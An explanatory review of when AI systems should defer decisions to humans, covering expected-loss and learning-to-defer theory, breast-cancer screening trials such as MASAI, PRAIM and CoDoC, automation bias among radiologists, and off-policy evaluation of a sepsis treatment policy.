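# When AI systems should hand decisions to humans or other agents in medicine, finance and tutoring

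## What a deferral policy is and what it must be compared with

A deferral policy is the rule that determines, for each case, whether an AI system makes the decision itself or defers, meaning it passes the decision to a person or another system. A program that reads scans can report the clear ones and send the rest to a radiologist. A fraud detector can block some payments and queue others for an investigator, and a tutoring program can draft a reply and hold it until a teacher approves it. The deferral rate is the share of cases the system passes on, and the human fallback is the person or team who receives them. Much of the theory comes from settings where a small, cheap model defers to a larger one.

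Delegation comes before deferral and gives a system the authority to make decisions, though researchers often use "delegation" for both. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating is more than splitting up work, because authority and responsibility move with the task and someone has to answer for the result. They want tighter control over actions that nobody can undo, such as executing a trade, than over tasks like drafting an email. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) proved that a person willing to hand an AI any decision needs near-perfect agreement with its values and great trust in its beliefs. Handing over one kind of decision can be rational even with a fair amount of mismatch, if the AI is accurate enough. A deferral policy operates within this more limited kind of delegation.

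### The expected-loss rule

A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, and an expected loss is its average over the ways a case might turn out, given what is known about it. For a case *x*, let L_AI(*x*) be the expected loss of the AI's best available action, L_H(*x*) the expected loss if the human decides, and *c* the cost of the review itself in time, money and delay. The basic rule is then:

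defer when L_AI(*x*) > L_H(*x*) + *c*

Each case adds its own loss to the total, so choosing the option with the lower loss in every case minimises the total. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states the rule in this form for an AI that is already built. If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, expected loss is the chance of being wrong, and the system should defer when the human's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than *c*.

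Few institutions can put a figure on *c*, the cost of a review, but most know how many cases their staff can review. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under mild conditions, setting a cost per review is equivalent to limiting the number of reviews. An institution can therefore rank cases by the human's advantage over the AI and defer from the top of the list until its reviewers are at capacity. The human's advantage on the last case deferred is the implied value of *c*.

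Take 1,000 cases, 700 of them easy and 300 hard, with these numbers of correct decisions:

| Who decides | Easy (700) | Hard (300) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 679 | 221 | 900 (90.0%) |
| Human alone | 665 | 255 | 920 (92.0%) |
| Human takes 300 cases at random, AI the rest (expected) | 675 | 231 | 906 (90.6%) |
| Human takes the 300 hard cases, AI the rest | 679 | 255 | 934 (93.4%) |

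On easy cases, the AI is right 97% of the time and the human 95%, so the AI decides. On hard cases, the AI is right 73.7% of the time and the human 85%, so the rule defers to the human as long as a review is weighted at less than about 0.113 of an error. This results in 34 fewer errors than the AI alone, roughly one for every nine reviews. It also results in 14 fewer errors than the human alone, with 700 fewer reviews.

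### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The idea began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used decision theory to work out how a machine reading worn or noisy characters could make the fewest errors for a given rate of rejection, meaning how often it declines to answer. Chow returned to this trade-off in 1970, and the resulting rule is known as Chow's rule. It assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a fixed loss *c* to a rejection. If the machine's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the machine should reject when *p* < 1 − *c*. At *c* = 0.1, it answers only when *p* is at least 0.9.

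Chow's rule does not account for who receives the rejected character. This is harmless if a clerk reads nearly all of them correctly. But if the human in the example got only 210 of the 300 hard cases right, the rule with *c* at 0.1 would still pass on all 300, and the total would drop to 889, below the AI's total when it works alone. The rule also depends on trustworthy probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates of *p* contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

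Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, added the human to the rule. They called the approach "learning to defer", which means training a model to choose between its own answer and an expert's. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on tumours without pigment. A reject option would send all of those tumours to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the detector should answer. They also proved that learning to defer reduces to the older reject option when the human's loss is the same on every case, because that constant can be included in *c*.

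Three years later Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into a practical training method. Minimising the combined error of human and machine directly is computationally hard, so they replaced it with a smoother stand-in. The model treats "defer" as one more label beside the ordinary ones and spreads its probability over all of them. For a training case with true label *y* and expert answer *m*, the loss is:

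−log *p*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] · log *p*(defer)

The bracket equals 1 when the expert was right and 0 otherwise. So putting probability on the true label always lowers the loss, but putting it on deferral does so only when the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss gives the optimal deferral decision when there is no restriction on the form of the model. Training the two parts together also lets a limited model concentrate on the cases where the human is weak. On 2,000 small photographs, with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes and guessed at the rest, their method reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for a method that modelled the AI's and the expert's reliability separately and then compared them.

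### What work of 2025 and 2026 corrected

The rule itself still holds. Recent work has mostly corrected ideas about how easily a system can learn it and what the human contributes.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) pointed out that minimising Mozannar and Sontag's loss, or one of its descendants, need not find a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule, even if the class of models in use contains one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traced a further difficulty with having several experts to the shared pool of probability, because two doctors who are both right on a case compete for it. One earlier fix rewards only the top-scoring correct expert, which pushes down the scores of the others and can make a rare specialist drop out altogether. Montreuil and colleagues score the classifier and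 each expert separately, and their loss did better than the standard one in all 36 matched comparisons on a set of clothing images.

Staff turnover is also a problem, because a learned deferral rule needs retraining when the experts change. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid training a deferral model. They use conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of one, and pick the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. Their method cut the number of labelled cases needed per expert by up to 91.3%.

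Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, found a limit that better training cannot remove. A human can beat the best possible prediction from the AI's data only by having information the AI lacks, such as a doctor's knowledge of a patient they have treated for years. The deferral rule lacks that information too, so it can use only the human's average accuracy over cases that look alike to the system. Suppose the doctor knows the history of half the patients in the 300 hard cases, and gets all of those cases right but only 70% of the others. The doctor's average is 85%, so the rule defers all 300 cases and the doctor gets 255 right. A rule that could tell which patients the doctor knew would defer only those 150 and leave the rest to the AI, and about 260 decisions would be right. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the two rules do equally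 well only if the hidden information never changes whether the human or the AI is more likely to be right.

Letting either the machine or the human decide alone can be worse than combining what they know. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a task with four possible answers that depend on two yes-or-no facts, where the machine sees one fact and the human sees the other. Even a rule with perfect hindsight about whose answer was right would still make mistakes, because neither sees both facts and sometimes both answer wrongly.

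Losses depend on the action taken, yet audits of human review often check only whether the reviewer knows something the model does not. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a human equals the expected extra loss from keeping the AI's action after hearing the human's view. If the view never changes the best action, consulting is worth nothing. Suppose a missed disease is five times as harmful as a false alarm, so that treatment is right whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in six. A radiologist whose reading raises the estimate from 30% to 60% adds a lot of information, but treatment is the right action at both estimates.

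The test used five radiologists, five chest conditions and 500 X-rays. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, review tended to be worth most in the cases where a reader most improved the model's forecast, with a mean correlation of 0.48. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily as misses, review had no estimated decision value in about 97% of the cases where reader and model disagreed most. This undermines disagreement as a guide to which cases need review, though I would not read it as an argument against review itself.

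The cost of a review isn't really fixed either. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets it vary with the length of the reviewers' queue.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

The simplest deferral policy uses only the AI's confidence, deferring whenever it falls below a set level. Jitkrittum and colleagues, who worked with pairs of models, found that such a threshold does as well as the optimal rule if ranking cases by the AI's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the fallback. The two orders always agree when the fallback is equally accurate on every case, but they can also agree when its accuracy varies. The human's accuracy varies in the 1,000-case example, and any threshold between 73.7% and 97% still picks out the right 300 cases. With the weaker human, who gets 70% of the hard cases right, the AI's advantage is larger on the hard cases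 than on the easy ones, so a threshold defers the wrong cases first.

Their experiments show three situations in which the orders differ. In the first, the fallback was a specialist trained mostly on pictures of dogs, and the threshold still sent it pictures of other things when the first model was uncertain. In the second, some training labels were random, so the threshold deferred cases that neither model could get right. In the third, the mix of cases changed between training and use. A small additional model that estimated the fallback's advantage did better than the threshold in all three, though it could overfit badly when that advantage was hard to predict.

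For a threshold to work, confidence must also track correctness. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the retained cases if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. Change over time can break this condition. On film ratings from after the training period, raising the threshold on a confidence score based on the number of past observations lowered accuracy as often as selecting cases at random did. Signals that accounted for recency or disagreement between models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

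### The baselines every test needs

Any test of a deferral policy needs five baselines: the human alone, the AI alone, random deferral at the policy's rate, deferral by a confidence threshold at that same rate, and current practice.

Random deferral at a rate *r* scores (1 − *r*) times the AI's accuracy plus *r* times the human's. Whenever the human is more accurate overall, even random deferral beats the AI alone, so beating the AI alone is weak evidence that a policy picks cases well. Suppose a policy in the example defers 300 cases and 180 of them are hard. It scores 91.8%, which is better than the AI alone and random deferral but worse than the human alone. It would match the human if about 195 of the 300 were hard. The policy may still be worth having for the 700 reviews it saves, but that is a claim about workload and should be presented as one.

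*System Switch* (2026), which paired fast decision models with slower fallback models, shows the opposite problem. For one trained model, deferring by confidence to a weaker fallback beat deferring at random but never beat using the fast model alone. Even for the two most accurate models without task-specific training, choosing what to defer by confidence was no better than choosing at random.

Comparing a learned policy with a confidence threshold shows whether the policy is worth the extra data and complexity. Whether anyone should switch to it depends on how it compares with current practice, which differs from place to place. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) contrast an online platform that adds human moderators to an automated process with a hospital that adds a model to a process run by doctors. The platform needs to measure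 the effect of adding the moderators, while the hospital needs to measure the effect of adding the model.

Overall scores can hide harm to one group, so the comparisons need to be repeated for each group. In an experiment on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. Combining the two with a confidence-based deferral rule raised the gap to 0.449.

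### Kinds of safety constraint

The expected-loss rule will trade any harm for a large enough saving. A safety constraint is a condition that the policy must meet however much efficiency it costs. The main kinds are:

- Lists of permitted actions set out what the system may do, and everything else goes to a person.
- Hard limits block an action, such as an order above a certain size, and neither the user nor the system can override them.
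- Probability limits cap how often a particular error may happen, such as a missed diagnosis.
- Reviewer capacity caps how many cases the human fallback can take.
- Escalation triggers force a deferral when a warning sign appears in the case or someone asks for a human.
- Staged review starts with close human checking and relaxes it as evidence of safe performance builds up.

Designers can combine these and attach further conditions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes authority that applies only in one region, expires on a set date, needs several people's approval, or passes only a limited distance down a chain of agents. A hard limit applies to every action, whereas a probability limit applies to the average over many cases, so a system can meet it while failing one group of patients or customers. A weakness of staged review is that organisations under pressure tend to keep expanding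 the AI's authority. *HAIF* (2026) therefore asks teams to record error rates and to treat reducing that authority as routine.

### Testing on past records

Offline validation means testing a policy on records of past decisions. A predictor is fairly easy to test this way because its guess does not alter the recorded outcome. A deferral policy is harder to test because it changes who acts, and the record may show only what the person or system in charge at the time decided and what followed.

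If the records contain both the AI's and the human's answers for the deferred cases, Palomba and colleagues can calculate the effect of deferral on accuracy for each of those cases, given the correct answers. If each case has an answer from only the AI or the human, the researchers compare cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it. This estimates the effect for borderline cases, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike, but does not show what would happen if the threshold were moved far.

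## Breast-cancer screening: using AI to decide how many doctors read a scan

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of each breast, usually every one to three years. In much of Europe two radiologists read every scan. In Germany the two work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they and at least one head radiologist decide together at a consensus conference. In the UK the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may arbitrate. The result is either "normal" or a recall, which means inviting the woman back for further tests.

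Cancers are rare and easy to overlook, so screening programmes pay for two readings. Because cancers are rare, nearly all second readings are of healthy women's scans, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. An AI system could identify which scans need a second reader, or perhaps which need a reader at all.

Three studies tested different ways of using AI to decide how many doctors read a scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported PRAIM, a German study that compared readers with and without AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven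 deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) simulated a system called CoDoC on old British scans. Each cell below gives the AI-supported figure first, then the figure for double reading without AI.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational comparison | Simulation on past records |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 461,818 | 25,856 |
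| Cancer detection | 6.4 v 5.0 per 1,000 women | 6.7 v 5.7 per 1,000 women (adjusted) | 68.3% v 67.6% of cancers |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 20.9 v 19.4 | 37.4 v 38.3 (adjusted) | 41 v 48 |
| Human workload | 44.2% fewer readings | Not compared | 0.7 v 2.1 readings per scan |

In MASAI and PRAIM, the AI influenced how much human attention a scan received, but at least one radiologist read every scan. CoDoC would let the AI give some results without a radiologist.

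### MASAI: one reader for most scans, two for the riskiest

In MASAI, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About the riskiest 1% of scans carried an extra flag, and readers were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Readers could see the score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only at the end of their reading. A reader in doubt could send the case to a consensus meeting. The software failed on 342 scans, which received standard double reading instead.

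A random number generator assigned each woman to AI-supported or standard reading after the radiographer had taken the images. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should have differed only in how radiologists read their scans, so the 29% rise in detection (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) can be attributed to the AI-supported procedure. The AI-supported group had 83 more recalls but only seven more false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which had not grown into surrounding tissue, and none of these was of the lowest grade.

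The trial, though, changed several things at once. Compared with standard practice, most scans had one reader instead of two, every reader saw an AI risk score, and the higher-scoring scans also had AI marks. Because the trial was randomised, it shows that these changes together led to more cancers being found, but it can't show the effect of removing the second reader alone. A small drop in cancers found among low-scoring scans could be masked by a larger increase among the others. Separating the effect of removing a reader from the effect of the AI's help would take a third group, in which two readers both had that help.

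Hernström and colleagues also note as limitations that the trial used one brand of AI and one brand of X-ray machine, and that it took place in a Swedish programme that recalls few women by international standards.

### Why interval cancers are the safety test

Detection rates count the cancers that a programme catches. A woman whose cancer the readers miss gets the same normal result as a healthy woman and has no biopsy, so screening data alone can't tell the two apart. A procedure could find more cancers overall while missing more of one dangerous kind. In MASAI, AI-supported readers found 31 lobular cancers, a type that can look subtle on a mammogram, against 40 with standard reading. That difference may well be due to chance, but even if it were real, it wouldn't show in the overall detection rate. Higher detection can also include overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would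 never have harmed the woman.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round, or within two years if no further round is due. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. They are the most direct evidence of harm from a policy that removes a reader, because they include cancers in women whom that reader might have recalled.

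MASAI's researchers made the interval-cancer rate their main outcome and had to wait two years for it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93, respectively.

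The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Here the margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, or about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. The result is good evidence against a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't establish a fall. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

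Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355). This difference is less reassuring than it looks, because extra detections raise sensitivity whether or not they help patients. Two random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more on record. Chance could explain part of that gap. Much of the rest is probably cancer that AI-supported readers found early and that nobody has yet found in the control group, where it may surface at a later round or never. Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening rounds will give a better idea of how many of the extra detections helped patients.

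### PRAIM: "normal" tags and a safety net

PRAIM took place in Germany's national programme, at 12 sites with 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read each scan, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use a viewer with built-in AI. Vara, which made the viewer, also employed some of the study's authors.

The AI sorted scans into three groups. It tagged the least suspicious 57% as "normal", and readers could see the tag in their worklist before opening the scan. About 1.5% were suspicious enough to trigger a "safety net". For these, an alert outlining the suspicious area appeared only after the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious, and the radiologist could then change the verdict or reject the alert. The remaining scans were shown without any AI assessment.

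Readers saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women in those accepted cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the other reader may have caught some.

The comparison with ordinary reading is weaker evidence than MASAI's because the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. Some read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer and then read the rest in their old software, which had better zoom controls and made it easier to share notes with colleagues who did not use the AI. As a result, the scans read without AI contained more cancer to begin with. The researchers learned of this habit during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

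Their correction estimated each scan's chance of an AI-supported reading from which pair of radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it normal. It then gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI support. In the raw data, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After adjustment, the gain in detection grew to 17.6% and recalls were slightly lower with AI.

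The correction is reasonable, but it works only if those two factors capture everything that influenced both the radiologists' choice and the outcome. The researchers ran a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the correction works, and found a difference of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This is evidence against a very large bias, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was in situ cancer, which may never become invasive. The other 0.4 was invasive cancer, and that increase could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers, and they say two to three years of follow-up will be needed to tell useful early detection from overdiagnosis.

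PRAIM also can't show how much time AI saved, because the researchers could measure reading times only in the AI viewer. The median was 16 seconds for scans the AI tagged normal and 30 seconds for scans it left untagged, but scans that look normal would probably be quicker to read even without AI.

### CoDoC: learning when to trust the score

CoDoC is a layer on top of an existing diagnostic AI. It uses only the AI's risk score for a scan to choose between accepting the AI's decision and deferring to the usual doctors, who then read the scan without AI help. It learns when to defer from past scans for which the AI's score, the doctors' decision and whether the woman had cancer are all known.

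The method chooses a weight *λ* between 0 and 1 for sensitivity and gives the remaining weight, 1 − *λ*, to specificity, the share of healthy women who correctly get a normal result. Suppose that a score is high enough for the AI to recall the woman. Deferring at that score helps healthy women whom the doctors would clear, and harms women with cancer whom the doctors would also clear. If *f*(*z*, cleared | healthy) is the proportion of healthy women who have score *z* and whom the doctors clear, and the other terms follow the same pattern, CoDoC should defer when:

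(1 − *λ*) · *f*(*z*, cleared | healthy) > *λ* · *f*(*z*, cleared | cancer)

At scores where the AI would give a normal result, deferring helps women with cancer whom the doctors would recall, at the price of false alarms. The condition becomes:

*λ* · *f*(*z*, recalled | cancer) > (1 − *λ*) · *f*(*z*, recalled | healthy)

This is the expected-loss rule with different losses for missed cancers and false alarms, and it does not include a loss for the doctors' time. With *λ* at 0.5, one missed cancer in the British test data counts as much as about 61 false alarms, because there were about 61 healthy women for every woman with cancer.

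Under these conditions, the doctors usually decide cases whose scores fall within a band, and the AI decides the rest. Earlier researchers searched directly for the band that did best on past cases. But when there are few cancers to learn from, many bands fit those cases equally well, so CoDoC first smooths the estimated proportions. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 past cases. On the large British data set, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

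The test scans came from two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015, and 414 of the 25,856 women had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The AI alone had lower sensitivity than double reading (64.9% against 67.6%) and lower specificity (93.9% against 96.1%). When CoDoC chose between the two, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%. The AI gave the final result for about two-thirds of the women. Among women over 70, for whom the AI raised too many false alarms, CoDoC deferred to double reading more often, even though it had no information about age.

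Because the women were followed for 39 months, the simulation counts many cancers that the original readers missed and a shorter follow-up would also have missed. But no doctor in the study worked with CoDoC. The simulation assumes that radiologists who receive only the deferred scans would decide exactly as they did when they read every scan. They might decide differently, because deferred scans are more likely to show cancer and the radiologists would know it. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as "hypothetical". The results are a good reason to run a trial, but they are only weak evidence that an AI should clear women without a radiologist reading their scans.

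Deferring to doctors doesn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and it improved three of them. The two most accurate systems gained almost nothing, even when the researchers gave CoDoC the test answers in advance and allowed it up to ten separate score bands. So no rule based only on those two systems' scores could have done much better than using the AI alone.

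### Do readers catch the AI's mistakes?

All three designs rely on radiologists to correct the AI's mistakes in the cases that reach them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, would make those corrections less likely.

The Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes a well-known 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard diagnostic categories. The radiologists saw suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%.

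In a newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a real commercial AI. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on those scans slightly less often when using the AI.

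However, on 14 healthy women's scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, readers' specificity was higher with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). The false alarms seem to have been fairly easy to dismiss. The AI's failures to mark a cancer were more dangerous, because readers appear to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was there. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the researchers want AI makers to prioritize reducing missed cancers. They also warn against adding more marks, since scans with four or more took longer to read.

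Another experiment seems at first to show the opposite. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists the findings of a first reader, either an AI or a colleague. The radiologists' odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them the source of the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

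Most of those extra corrections reversed false alarms, which fits what Taib and colleagues saw. But the corrections didn't make up for the AI's additional errors. Final accuracy was 80.8% and sensitivity 85.2% when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% and 90.7% when a radiologist did.

None of these experiments measures the rate of harm in a real screening programme. AI errors were far more common than they would be in practice. In Taib and colleagues' set, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Those readers also always read the scans without AI first, and no comparison group read them twice without AI. The direction of the effect is more useful than its size, and it suggests that the main risk comes from scans an AI has wrongly called safe.

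The trials protect against this only in part. MASAI's hidden marks gave readers a chance to form their own view of where a cancer might be, and readers were clearly willing to disagree with high scores, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag. But Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed the low scores from the beginning, hoping for a "beneficial bias" in which readers raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and look harder at high-risk ones. When the AI gives a woman's cancer a low score, the same bias makes her only reader more likely to miss it. MASAI's interval-cancer result is the best available check on this danger, since it includes any cancers that readers missed because of a low score.

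In PRAIM, the safety net showed the AI's suspicions only after the reader had given a verdict, and readers rejected about half the alerts they saw. The "normal" tag was shown without that delay. Among scans with that tag, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 AI-supported examinations (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 without AI support (0.23 per 1,000). Automation bias could explain that gap, but so could chance or the radiologists' choice of which scans to read with AI. The AI-supported readers also recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" tags, which suggests they weren't simply following the tag.

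CoDoC avoids this bias on the scans it defers, because the doctors reading them don't see the AI's opinion. No human reviews the scans it doesn't defer, so nobody can be biased by the AI or notice its mistakes.

### Removing the reader from low-risk scans

Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's data to estimate what would happen if nobody read the scans tagged normal. Cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, while recalls would fall by 15% and the reading workload by 56.7%. Detection would hardly change because radiologists had found only 20 cancers among the tagged scans in the AI group. But those radiologists had seen the tags, which may have led them to miss cancers. The number missed can't be estimated without data on interval cancers.

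A Spanish trial published in 2026 tested the idea prospectively. According to the trial's abstract on the website of France's Institut National du Cancer, 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed in two ways in parallel. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI classed low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every scan also had a standard reading, so no woman had to depend on the AI alone.

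*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, published by AuntMinnie, reports that in a Spanish trial the AI strategy spared radiologists from reading about two-thirds of scans and raised detection by 15%. Recalls also rose by nearly 15%, whereas the German simulation had predicted a fall of the same size. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the programmes, AI systems and thresholds differed. However, the simulation assumed that radiologists would treat the remaining scans as before, while the trial measured what they did. The trial's main outcomes were workload, detection and recall, which do not show how many cancers would be found later in women whom the AI had cleared.

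Health services are moving more cautiously than this. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, but in the procedure MASAI tested, at least one radiologist still reads every scan. The UK is testing a similar step in a study of 700,000 women at 30 sites, to see whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The study includes more than six times as many women as MASAI, so it could measure a change in interval cancers far more precisely if the researchers follow the women for long enough.

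## Sepsis treatment: testing a policy on old intensive-care records

A treatment policy is harder to test on old records than a system that reads mammograms, because a drug changes what happens to the patient next. The record of a patient who received one dose doesn't directly show how that patient would have done on a different dose. Testing is even harder in intensive care because doctors adjust treatment many times over several days, and the most important outcome, survival, is known only at the end.

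Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors give fluids through a drip to restore blood pressure, then add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, if fluids are not enough. Too much of either can do harm, and the right balance between them is still disputed. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

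### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to find that balance with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which sequence of actions earns the highest total reward. The system is old, but the arguments about how they tested it apply to every later system of its kind.

The researchers trained the policy on MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Of these, 17,083 were sepsis cases that met their criteria. They cut up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. A clustering program then sorted the steps into 750 groups, called states, in which patients were similar. Each step had 25 possible actions,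 combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each was none, and the other four were quartiles of the doses doctors had given.

The program counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. It assigned a reward of +100 if a patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. From the counts and rewards, it calculated the best action in every state. It had no rule for deferring, so it suggested a dose for every patient every four hours, which a doctor could accept or reject.

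Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the policy, each from a different clustering of patient data, and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. They tested it on records of 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. The AI's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. It would have given less fluid on average than the doctors did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with their 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the suggested ones.

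A score of 84.5 on this scale means that at most about 8% of patients die, compared with 16.4% in the hospitals that supplied the test records. Halving sepsis deaths by adjusting two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, so the estimate deserves close scrutiny.

The records had limits too. MIMIC-III comes from one hospital, and its newest cases date from 2012. The AI had some laboratory results before the doctors could have seen them. The second database had no 90-day survival data, so the researchers used deaths in hospital instead. They also excluded 331 of its 459 intensive-care units because of poor record-keeping.

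### Importance sampling

The 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would have done from data gathered under another. The usual method is importance sampling. It gives more weight to past patients whose treatment happens to resemble what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the basic estimator:

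V = (1/*N*) · Σ *w*ₙ · *R*ₙ

*w*ₙ = Π [ π_new(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_doctor(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ]

V is the estimated value of the new policy, *N* the number of patients and *R*ₙ the total reward for patient *n*, such as +100 for survival. The weight *w*ₙ is the product of one fraction for each step of that patient's stay. At step *t* the patient was in state *s*ₜ and received action *a*ₜ. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose that action in that state, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. Researchers estimate the doctors' probability from the records.

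Suppose a stay has two steps, and doctors choose the recommended dose half the time at the first and a quarter of the time at the second. A patient who received the recommended dose at both steps has a weight of 2 × 4 = 8, so they count as eight patients. If the new policy always picks one dose at each step, a patient who received a different dose at either step has their weight multiplied by zero and drops out of the estimate.

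Over longer stays, almost no patients receive the recommended dose at every step. If doctors choose it 30% of the time at each of ten steps, the share of patients who match throughout is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. At that rate, 17,083 admissions would include an average of 0.1 matching patients. About nine in ten databases of that size would have no match, and if one had a single match, that patient would carry a weight of about 169,000. Even the 79,073 admissions in the second database would include an average of only about 0.5 matching patients.

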